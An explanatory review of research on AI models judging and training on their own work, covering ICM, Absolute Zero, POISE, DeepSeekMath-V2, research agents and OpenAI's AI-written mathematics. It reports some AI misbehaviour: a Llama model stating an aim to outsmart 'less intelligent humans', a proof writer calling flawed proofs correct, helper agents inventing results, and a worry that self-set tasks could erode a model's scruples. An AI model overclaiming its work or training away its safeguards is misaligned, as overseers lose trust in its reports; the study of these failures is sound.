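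V peaked at about step 130 for Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model. The table shows the model's results at that step and at the end of training. All figures are percentages except those for summaries, which are correlations with human ratings.

| What the model judged | Before | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation examples, hardest criteria | 60.8 | 73.7 | 75.9 |
| Same examples, all criteria | 92.1 | 95.3 | 89.7 |
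| Medical answers | 82.5 | 85.9 | 82.9 |
| Which of two responses is better | 76.0 | 79.1 | 77.8 |
| Summaries | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |
| Professional tasks | 73.1 | 74.7 | 71.5 |

The first row shows the largest gain but is the least fair test, because Liu and colleagues used those labels to choose when to stop training. The last four rows come from separate tests, which all show smaller gains. After step 130, the model kept improving on the hardest validation criteria but got worse at everything else, so someone tracking only the first row would have continued training.

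Larger models may be more stable. Qwen3.6-27B gained 3.9 points on the hardest criteria and finished training above its starting level on every test. However, Liu and colleagues trained it with a penalty for moving away from the original model, which they didn't use for the smaller model, so size may not be the reason.

*RecurSE* gives the most direct evidence so far that an improving judge can help train itself. With a frozen checker, accuracy on the hardest criteria peaked at 62.7%, compared with 73.7% when the checker was continually updated. But the frozen checker did about as well on summaries. An external 27-billion-parameter checker did better than self-checking on summaries and on choosing between two responses, but much worse on medical answers. Liu and colleagues call updating the judge and checker together indispensable, but these mixed results don't support so strong a claim.

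The better judge also helped train a model to give better answers. Liu and colleagues had the 27-billion-parameter judge label preference pairs, then trained a model of the same size on them. The model's score rose by 0.6 points on GPQA, the science test, and by 1.6 and 2.4 points on two tests of following guidelines and procedures. Labels the judge produced before its own training lowered the GPQA score and barely changed the other two. The experiment connected the two halves of a self-evaluation loop, better judging and better answering, but nobody has reported repeating the cycle with the improved model.

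The training reward used no human labels, but the loop still needed an outside check to determine when to stop, as did Shafayat and colleagues' majority-voting runs. A laboratory can easily supply one hundred examples, but a check that small is fairly imprecise. At step 130, the 95% confidence interval for V ran from 0.685 to 0.797. The reported figures also imply that the checker's scores were still off by about one point on average, on a scale that goes up to 4.

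### Choosing labels that fit together

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), an algorithm from the AI company Anthropic that puts a version of Byrnes's discernment into practice. ICM starts with unlabelled claims, such as "this solution is correct", and looks for the true-or-false labels that are most consistent with one another according to a pretrained model.

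The main part of the score is mutual predictability. The algorithm hides one label, shows the model the other examples with their labels, and reads off the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every example and adds up the logarithms:

P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

Here D is the labelled set, xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. If the model gives each of four hidden labels a probability of 0.9, the total is about −0.42, compared with about −2.77 if it can only guess and gives each label 0.5. The score is therefore highest when the labels seem to follow a single rule that the model can recognise.

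Suppose the claims are that honesty is more harmless than lying, that lying is more harmless than honesty, that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, and that cheating is more harmless than writing correct code. Labels that favour honesty and correct code fit a single idea of harmlessness. It would also be logically consistent to favour honesty and cheating, but each of those labels would make the other harder to predict.

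Mutual predictability has an obvious loophole, which is to give every claim the same label. ICM therefore counts the contradictions, I(D), and subtracts them:

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

The constant α sets the balance between the two parts. The rules for contradictions are simple. Two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be correct, and response A can't be better than B if B is better than A. Without these rules, the algorithm almost always gave every comparison between chatbot responses the same label, but it usually still found good labels on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

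Trying every combination of labels for thousands of claims would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step. It starts by giving about eight claims random labels. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label the model finds most likely, and repairs any contradictions this causes. If U rises, the algorithm keeps the change. If U falls, it keeps the change with probability e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in U (a negative number) and T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. The algorithm accepts a drop of 5 with probability 61% when T is 10, but only 8% when T is 2. Accepting drops early on lets the search escape from labels that fit together reasonably well but could fit better. The algorithm can also relabel claims, so even starting with eight wrong labels did only moderate damage.

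Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the labels. The table compares their accuracy (%) with that of models trained on other labels.

| Task | Benchmark labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Is this claim true? | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
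| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

In the third row, the benchmark labels came from single human annotators, while the test used the majority view of four people. People scored only 60% on the last task, so ICM brought out an ability that human labellers lacked. The results looked so good that Wen and colleagues suspected an error, so they repeated the search on a copy of the data without the labels. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model.

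The errors in ICM's labels also did less harm than random ones, since models did worse when Wen and colleagues gave them equally accurate labels with randomly placed mistakes. But in reinforcement learning, Wilson and colleagues found that random mistakes were safer than patterned ones. One of several differences between the experiments is that Wen and colleagues put the labelled examples in the model's prompt, where a consistent set may make the task clearer even if some labels are wrong.

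The most ambitious test used Claude 4 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Wen and colleagues used ICM with the pretrained version of the model to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and used the reward model to train an assistant. They trained a second assistant using a reward model built on the human labels Anthropic uses in production. The two assistants had similar average scores, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels are better in those last two areas, where answers are clearly right or wrong.

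This is strong evidence that a capable model already contains much of what human labellers would teach it about being helpful. It is weaker evidence about correctness, because another Anthropic reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, graded both assistants. ICM labelled the data once and the resulting assistant never labelled more, so the experiment was not a self-evaluation loop.

### When the clearest pattern is the wrong one

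ICM can only find a concept that already stands out to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing, which is hardly a fault, since nobody could have inferred the rule from that instruction.

A more worrying failure occurs when the instructions are clear but something else in the data is more noticeable. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several methods for getting labels from a model without supervision. One dataset contained political statements, which a model could sort by whether they were true or by which side they favoured. When the prompt asked about truth, all but one of the methods produced labels that matched political leaning better than truth. On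 a set of online comments, most methods produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked for explicitness.

The scoring function in ICM offers no obvious protection against this. Labels that sort statements by party rather than by truth are easy to predict from one another and need not break any of the function's rules, so they could score very well. A self-evaluation loop might then train the model to rely more on party when someone asks it for facts, and the labels would look more coherent as it did so.

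A person who read a few dozen of the labels would probably notice. Wen and colleagues say people would still need to check whether the model has understood the concept as intended. But they designed the method for tasks that people can't evaluate reliably, where noticing would be much harder.

### Favouring one's own answers

A model may also prefer answers that resemble its own, which researchers call self-preference. Some of this bias is harmless when a model trains on its own judgments. If a judge adds a point to every answer it wrote, marks of 3, 2, 2 and 1 become 4, 3, 3 and 2. The differences between the marks stay the same, so the extra point doesn't affect methods that compare a model's answers with one another.

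The harm comes from mistakes that the judge shares with the writer. If a model wrongly believes that a theorem applies to a problem, it will probably use the theorem in its solution and then approve that step when it checks the solution. *Trend 2 — The bottleneck is the critic, not the generator*, a digest of research papers, reports that in a comparison of 37 models, models checked solutions from other model families better than their own or their own family's. It also reports that further training after the initial stage tended to make models worse at checking themselves and better at checking other families.

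If that result is sound, it is a problem for the proposal. The most capable models have had a lot of this training, and it may have made them better at judging answers other than their own. A laboratory could use a judge from another company, but then the system would no longer be judging itself. However, the same digest describes an 11-billion-parameter model whose score as a judge of images and text rose from 0.38 to 0.51 without human annotations, so a judge can improve without human labels.

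### Correcting one's own reasoning

Asking a model to review its answers and fix any mistakes can lower its accuracy, because it may also spoil correct answers. Suppose it gets 80 questions out of 100 right. If a review corrects 30% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones, the model gains six correct answers and loses eight. To break even, it has to be four times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. A more accurate model has to be a better judge of its answers to break even, and at 95% accuracy it has to be 19 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

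Earlier models often weren't good enough at judging their own answers. Liu and colleagues think naive self-checking can reinforce faulty reasoning, and cite work by Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati on reasoning and planning as one reason.

Models have become a good deal better at finding their own mistakes, as the progress on Harth's card puzzle showed, so older results don't prove that current models can't do it. But outside checks helped shape self-checking in reasoning models such as R1. The improvement is less clear for facts, since longer reasoning didn't help much in Davidson and colleagues' basketball test.

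## Experiments in which part of the check comes from outside

Most of the loops described so far had an outside check, if only a hundred labelled examples that the researchers used to decide when to stop. Other researchers build the check into the training and try to keep it small or easy to obtain. The check might be a program that runs code, a website that responds to clicks, or a set of grades from mathematicians. Their experiments give some idea of how little outside checking is enough.

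### Inventing tasks for a program to check

RLVR normally needs people to write or collect the questions. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind Intuitor, removed these questions and their answers and kept only the checking program. The same language model sets coding tasks and solves them, and a Python interpreter, the software that runs Python programs, works out the right answers.

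Every task consists of a program, an input and the output that the program gives for it. For example, a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates turns the input [3, 1, 3] into the output [1, 3]. The model practises three types of task, each with a different part missing:

- **Deduction.** The model sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction.** The model sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that would produce it. Any such input counts, so [1, 3, 1] is as good an answer as [3, 1, 3].
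- **Induction.** The model sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. The interpreter then tests it on examples that the model hasn't seen.

Before a task enters training, the interpreter runs the proposed program twice. It rejects programs that crash or give a different output the second time, and a filter rejects those that use risky software packages.

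The model also earns a reward for setting tasks of useful difficulty. If s is the share of its attempts at a task that succeed, then

reward for setting the task = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

The reward for a task is 0.75 if the model solves it in two of eight attempts, and 0.25 if it solves it in six. Tasks that the model always or never solves get no reward, because there is little to learn from them. The formula gives the highest reward to tasks that the model rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. In R-Zero, the setter's reward was highest when about half of the solver's samples agreed.

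Training started from a single trivial example, a program that returns its input unchanged. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in code then improved from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests, though this training included no mathematics problems. Its average across the two, 50.4%, was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems that people had collected. On mathematics alone, three models trained on collected mathematics problems did better.

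Larger models gained more. The combined average rose by 5.7 points for the model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for the one with 7 billion and 13.2 for the one with 14 billion. On tests that resembled the training tasks, the smallest model seemed to level off, while the other two were still improving after 200 training steps.

Learning to set better tasks made little difference. Zhao and colleagues raised a general Qwen model's score from 39.8% to 46.8% with the full method, and to 45.4% when they trained it only to solve tasks. About four fifths of the gain therefore came from practising on checked tasks and did not require training the model to set better ones.

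Python supplies the correct answer to every task, and the researchers chose the three task types. The model had already learned from a great deal of human-written code and mathematics, so "zero data" describes only the last stage of its training. One Llama model trained this way wrote that its aim was to outsmart machines and "less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues concluded that the method still needs human oversight.

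### Is it AlphaZero for language models?

Zhao and colleagues compare their method to AlphaZero. The comparison is fair in one respect, since both systems learn from fixed rules. If it held in every respect, the model could keep getting stronger with more computation alone. One forum commenter called the method a model for superintelligence and asked for any argument that it couldn't become arbitrarily intelligent.

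Another commenter answered with research suggesting that RLVR doesn't enable a model to do anything the original couldn't already do in about 400 attempts, which would make RLVR a form of sharpening. Someone else cited work from Nvidia that seemed to show the opposite. In a further reply, a commenter pointed out that the model in that study had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, and that training mostly made its results worse when it had very many attempts. The same commenter accepted that reinforcement learning can teach entirely new abilities on simple enough problems, and thought the open question was whether it does so on interesting ones.

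One commenter also questioned whether models are short of tasks, citing an experiment in which repeating one or two questions for up to 2,000 steps worked nearly as well as training on thousands of questions. If that holds generally, a model's ability to invent endless tasks is less important than it seems.

The comparison with AlphaZero is also weak because a harder program isn't necessarily a better lesson in reasoning, whereas a stronger chess opponent usually is a better lesson in chess, where the aim is to beat strong opponents. The output of a program that scrambles a number through fifty rounds of arithmetic would be very hard to predict, but practising on it would teach a model little beyond careful arithmetic. The reward for setting tasks depends only on how often the model succeeds, so a tedious task can get the same reward as a deep one. One commenter worried about something worse,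 that the model might set tasks that are hard only because it is reluctant to do them, and so train itself out of its scruples.

Python can therefore supply as many correct answers as anyone wants, but it provides no check on whether the questions are worth answering.

### Learning from what happens next

*Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* (Mendes and Ritter, 2025) uses a weaker check. Its method, Self-Taught Lookahead, trains a value model on what happens after each action, but not on whether the task succeeded.

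The main test used WebShop, a simulated shopping site where an agent has to find and buy a product that matches a description. One language model, the policy, suggests clicks and stays fixed throughout. A second model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, learns to score each page by how likely it is to lead to the right purchase.

Suppose the agent wants a USB microphone for under $40 and is looking at a page of search results. The policy suggests three clicks, the site returns the three pages they lead to, and the value model scores those pages 2, 4 and 8 out of 10. The search page's new target is

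target for a page = γ × the highest score among the pages that follow it

With no discount (γ = 1), the target is 8, even if the value model originally gave the search page a 4. The training text also includes the best click, the page it led to and the value model's reasons for scoring that page highly. After training, the model can predict the next page and its value without clicking, so the agent can take the highest-scoring action at each step.

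The training used nearly 1,500 examples from 50 shopping tasks. With GPT-3.5 as the policy, success on 500 new tasks rose from 26.4% to 36.6%. That was about as good as using GPT-3.5 to score the pages, though GPT-4o reached 40.6%. The written reasons seem to have helped a lot. In a separate comparison, training on the new scores alone raised success from 30% to 34%, and adding the predicted pages and the reasons raised it to 42%.

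Self-Taught Lookahead also cost about a thirty-seventh as much to use as an earlier method that searched many paths through the site and used real rewards, and it visited about half as many pages. Mendes and Ritter compared the two on 50 tasks. Self-Taught Lookahead succeeded on 23 (46%) and the earlier method on 19 (38%). On the full test, another system, which used real rewards to train a much larger policy, reached 50.5%, and human experts reached 59.6%.

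The formula for the target has no reward in it, so a value model that gave every page the same score would never be corrected. The site shows the model which product a click leads to, but the model itself has to decide whether that is the right product. This probably works because a product page has a description and a price to compare with the request, which makes it easier to judge than a page of search results. One step of lookahead uses that better judgement to score the earlier page.

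After a second round of training, success fell back to 26.0%, roughly where it had started, because the value model was now predicting two steps ahead and the second predicted page often didn't match the real site.

The method did better over several rounds on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which you combine four numbers to make 24. The policy's own arithmetic replaced the website. Over four rounds, performance on puzzles seen in training rose for the first three rounds, while performance on new puzzles fell and then recovered. Mendes and Ritter suggest that performance on new puzzles fell at first partly because the value model had not yet learned from accurate scores at the end of the game. Those final scores are easy to get right, because you only have to check whether the last number left is 24, and each round can carry them back to earlier positions.

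### Reading a value from the model's activations

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) presents POISE, a method that gets a value estimate from inside the model. POISE relies on an outside check throughout, so it isn't the strong form of the proposal that the title suggests.

GRPO estimates a question's difficulty by attempting it many times, which leaves less computation for other questions. Using a separate critic roughly doubles the computing resources needed for training. Choi and colleagues thought the model's own activations might already contain the estimate. They trained a probe, a simple linear formula, to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly. Its inputs are the activations at the end of the question and at the end of the reasoning, along with the model's average uncertainty.

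The model makes two attempts at each question, and the training uses each attempt to set the baseline for the other:

advantage of attempt 1 = reward for attempt 1 − value predicted from attempt 2

Suppose the first attempt is right and the second is wrong. If the probe predicts 0.5 from the first attempt's activations and 0.4 from the second's, the first attempt's advantage is 1 − 0.4 = +0.6 and the second's is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The swap matters because a correct attempt's own activations may contain signs of success, which would raise the probe's prediction and reduce the attempt's advantage. Without the swap, average accuracy on seven mathematics tests was 40.7% instead of 50.1%.

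The main experiment used 92,000 automatically checked questions in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, POISE raised the average over 17 tests from 50.2% to 58.1%. With the same amount of computation, DAPO, a strong group-based method that makes eight attempts per question, reached 56.8%. (Shafayat and colleagues used a problem set that is also called DAPO.) On a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, POISE reached 49.9% and DAPO 48.0%. Using the other attempt's actual reward as the baseline instead of the probe's prediction lowered the average by about 1.6 points on both models.

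A full-sized critic did nearly as well as POISE on the mathematics tests, at 49.3%, so the probe's main advantage is that it needs so little computation. The probe also stayed accurate throughout training, even as the policy changed. In separate tests, similar probes worked on models as large as GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters.

This is good evidence that models contain information about their own chances of success, and that it is easy to extract. But the probe was trained to interpret the activations using real results from a program that checked every attempt. As Choi and colleagues say, the probe also doesn't check the model's reasoning. It estimates how hard a question is for the model, but doesn't show whether a particular attempt has gone wrong or at which step.

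The probe's errors can't train the model to give wrong answers either. Each baseline comes from a separate attempt, so a poor prediction makes the updates noisier without changing their average direction. The checking program alone determines what counts as correct. POISE therefore supports Sutskever's claim that value functions would make reinforcement learning more efficient, but it doesn't show whether a model could replace the reward.

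### A judge of proofs that starts from expert grades

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that the company later trained to judge proofs written in ordinary language. This design goes furthest towards a self-evaluation loop, because the model's own judgments eventually replace the human labels.

DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests and had a model write proofs for them. Mathematicians graded a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with small errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. The judge learned to list the faults in a proof and then grade it, with a reward of

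1 − |judge's grade − expert's grade|

Under this reward, a judge could still get full marks if it gave a bad proof the right grade for invented reasons. DeepSeek asked experts to grade the judge's written criticisms as well, and trained a second judge on those grades. This meta-judge checks whether the faults are real and whether they justify the grade. Adding its score to the reward raised the average quality of the criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the grades less accurate. However, the meta-judge supplied those quality scores.

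The proof writer needed training in honesty as well. When DeepSeek asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the judge could easily find mistakes. The company changed the reward to

0.76 × (grade of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment)

The judge grades the proof, and the accuracy term is high only if the writer's own grade matches the judge's and its criticisms of the proof are valid. A correct proof that the writer calls rigorous earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the writer correctly identifies its flaws and 0 if the writer grades it as perfect. The writer therefore scores highest by finding and fixing its mistakes before submitting the proof.

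Judge and writer then improved in alternation. Each new writer started from the latest judge, and each new judge started from a model that combined both skills. As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the experts took longer to grade its proofs. DeepSeek automated the grading in three steps:

1. The judge examines each proof many times.
2. Whenever it reports a fault, the meta-judge checks the report several times and decides by majority.
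3. If enough of the reports that give the lowest grade survive, the proof gets that grade. If no report of a fault survives, it gets a 1. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

This depends on a fault being easier to confirm than to find. A judge that finds a subtle gap only once in twenty readings can still label the proof correctly if it reads the proof often enough and can confirm the gap once it has been pointed out. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced the experts completely. DeepSeek says its quality checks found good agreement with expert opinion but doesn't give a figure.

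Mathematicians graded the final model's proofs on problems from three competitions. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four plus part of a fifth from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computation. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and assessed each one 64 times, then revised the best ones up to 16 times or until a proof passed all 64 assessments. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64, and on the others it usually found the real faults in its own work.

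So a model can learn to judge a kind of reasoning that no program could mark, and do it well enough to win medals. That is a stronger result than replacing the checker for integrals, since a program can check those. But Shao and colleagues compare the final model mainly with other companies' models, not with those from DeepSeek's own earlier rounds, so their results don't show how much the two rounds without expert labels added. Repeated checking also fails if the judge can never see a certain kind of mistake, because all 64 readings will miss it and the automatic procedure will label the proof correct. Since the writer starts as a copy of the judge, it may well make that kind of mistake.

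### Comparing the four designs

| Design | Who sets the tasks | What does the checking | What the model learns | How long improvement lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | The model | A Python interpreter, on every task | To set and solve coding tasks | Past 200 steps in the two larger models; the smallest levelled off |
| Self-Taught Lookahead | An existing set of shopping tasks, or number puzzles | The website shows what each click does, but the model judges the result | To score unfinished tasks | One round of shopping; up to four rounds of number puzzles, unevenly |
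| POISE | An existing set of questions | Checking programs, on every attempt | To answer questions, with a probe that predicts success | Throughout one training run; longer runs remain untested |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Mathematics contests | Experts in the early rounds, then the model's own judges | To write proofs and judge them | Several rounds, the last two without expert labels, but with no separate scores for each |

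The outside check can evidently be much smaller than a set of human-written solutions. A program that runs code is enough to turn a model's own tasks into useful practice. At least for competition proofs, experts can also stop labelling once they have trained a judge and a second judge to check it. But none of the four experiments shows a model improving over many rounds with no outside check at any stage. Self-Taught Lookahead, which had the weakest check, also had the shortest clear run of improvement, as someone sceptical of the strong form would expect.

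That pattern is only suggestive, because the experiments differ in nearly every other way. Shopping and proof-writing are very different tasks, the models range from small open ones to DeepSeek's largest, and Self-Taught Lookahead never trained the policy. Its second round on WebShop failed because the model couldn't predict web pages two steps ahead, and a reward at the end might not have fixed that. A controlled test would keep the model, tasks and training the same and change only the check. Shafayat and colleagues came closer to this when they compared training on majority votes with training on correct answers, and only the copy trained on votes collapsed.

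### Making open-ended work checkable

All four designs deal with tasks that have a fairly definite result. Essays and summaries don't, but researchers have tried to turn such work into something a program can mark. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025), for example, proposes making it multiple choice. A program can then mark the model's choice, although the better option has to be decided beforehand.

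Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, avoid that decision by turning the task into a game based on *Who Is the Spy?*, a party game. Several players, all run by language models, summarise the same report, but one of them, the spy, gets a copy with important passages missing. The players read all the summaries and vote on who the spy is. The program that runs the game picked the spy, so it can mark every vote as right or wrong without a human label or an opinion on which summary is best.

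This protects the voters from the collapse that ruins majority voting. The program picks the spy at random, so a model that always accuses player three in a four-player game is right only a quarter of the time.

The writers don't have the same protection, because their reward depends on how many votes they attract, and those votes are a model's judgements. *From RLVR to RLSVR* labels this part of the reward non-verifiable in its description of the algorithm. Training makes the voters better at spotting missing information, which is part of judging a summary, but a summary can include every important fact and still be badly organised. This skill is an even smaller part of judging a story, since a dull story may use every detail of its brief.

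Wang and colleagues report win rates of 75.4% for summaries and 77.3% for creative writing with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and say that writing which attracted more suspicion also tended to be worse. Because a win rate is also a judgement about quality, these figures are weaker evidence than scores on problems with known answers, such as those in mathematics. There, the reported gains are 6.16% for the same model and 8.97% for a smaller one. The method extends outside checks to the information in open-ended writing, but the model still judges the other aspects of quality.

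## What laboratories' own systems show about self-evaluation

Most of the training experiments used models far smaller than the ones AI companies sell or keep for their own research. Reports on frontier systems give a better idea of how well the best models judge work that nobody can check quickly. But the projects they describe weren't designed to test a self-evaluation loop, and some of the reports are companies' accounts of their own products.

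### Two research projects graded by experts

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. An agent is a language model with software that lets it run programs, search the web and work for long periods on its own. One question was whether changing a language model's weights could control its personality traits separately. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is losing accuracy because the data have changed. The original papers' lead authors graded the results as if they were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

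Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and a separate budget for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with very little human help. Both graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They objected to the choice of data and to conclusions that the experiments didn't support. For instance, one agent tried a few ways of using the table model's internal workings and, when those didn't help, concluded that no other way would.

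A bad value function seems to explain much of what went wrong. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aim within ten hours, after small experiments that were too weak to be conclusive. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. Then they made the opposite mistake and kept polishing papers that had little chance of acceptance. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

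A separate agent, which could see only the finished paper and a review form, assessed each of the agents' drafts and never accepted one. It found many of the faults that the human experts later found, such as personality traits picked because they were easy to separate. But it listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and it mostly gave a "Weak Reject" to work that the experts rejected outright. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, and they gave too much weight to the one outside reviewing tool that recommended acceptance.

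Kirgis and colleagues see signs of a generation-verification gap here, because the reviewer could apparently tell that the papers weren't good enough while the writer couldn't produce better ones. If such a reviewer were reliable, its verdicts could serve as a reward in training. But both papers were bad, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. To rule that out, the reviewer would also have to be tested on good papers.

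The experiment also weakens the idea that selection is the main thing models lack. The agents started with sensible ideas and received largely correct criticism, but they couldn't turn that criticism into a better experiment. A more accurate judge might have persuaded them to start again sooner, but they would still have needed a better idea.

Self-checking worked better when the agent could check a claim directly. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a helper agent invented or misrepresented a result, and the main agent caught all five. In separate tests on standard benchmarks, they also found that frontier models remained poor at telling whether they had succeeded at a task, even as they succeeded more often. Choi and colleagues could predict success from a model's activations, so a model may contain this information without using it well.

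Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the researchers are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to happen soon, and they disclose this. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways on one of the questions with different software, so the original setup probably didn't cause the failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, and even a few clear successes would change the conclusions considerably.

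### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

Proofs should be easier to judge than research papers. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and an average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

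About 42% of the main results have a machine-checked proof in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. In August, by contrast, OpenAI had formalised the proofs in a much smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI warns that some of the results without a Lean proof could contain problems and promises to fix them quickly, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers.

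OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

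These numbers can't be used to calculate an error rate, because they include only the errors that someone has noticed. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof, which are more than half of the total.

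Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. The mathematician also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". Either the proof or GPT-5.6 Sol's verdict is wrong, and another model's opinion wouldn't settle which.

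Measuring how well the unreleased model judges its own proofs requires knowing how many of the 4,000 problems it claimed to have solved and how many of those claims were right. It would be an excellent judge if it solved several hundred and reported failing on the rest, but a poor one if it claimed to have solved nearly all of them and people and Lean had to find the good proofs. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help. OpenAI also plans to add more Lean proofs, and each attempt to formalise a result will test a claim the model has already made.

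In 2025 an earlier OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and gave no answer to the sixth. Two of its developers described this to Scientific American as progress against models' tendency to make up answers. The evidence from research problems is less encouraging. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI presents its attempts at ten unpublished problems set by leading mathematicians and says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. The company first claimed that six of the attempts were probably right, then reduced this to at least five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*.

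Even a proof that Lean accepts needs some human checking. In September OpenAI announced that its model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. It said the model took 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the Lean code with the written paper and found that they don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Lean checks only the proof in the code, so its acceptance doesn't show that a different argument in the paper is correct.

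In October OpenAI also claimed a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles, has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five physicists is holding the proof back until they are convinced it is correct. They would have much less to check if the model could reliably judge a proof of that length itself.

### Alignment research with a score to aim at

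Agents have done much better at research when they had a numerical score to improve. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on Claude agents that worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. It asked them to reduce ten kinds of failure in other models, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Chen, Wen and Kirchner explain in the full report, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, that progress in alignment research is generally hard to measure, but that public benchmarks already measure failures like these.

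For each failure, Claude searched the literature, proposed a training method and data, trained the model, tested it and tried again. Anthropic measured success by the share of the safety gap that Claude closed. The gap is the distance between the model's original score and a perfect one, so raising a score from 60 to 80 out of 100 closes half of it. Anthropic rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and a monitoring agent read each method before Claude ran it.

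Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that Claude hadn't seen during the research and on models up to 4.7 times larger, which makes it less likely that Claude had only found tricks for passing particular tests.

On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while six experienced human researchers averaged 20%. This difference is less impressive than it looks. Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run and could learn from each score, while the researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Anthropic itself doesn't treat this as a direct comparison.

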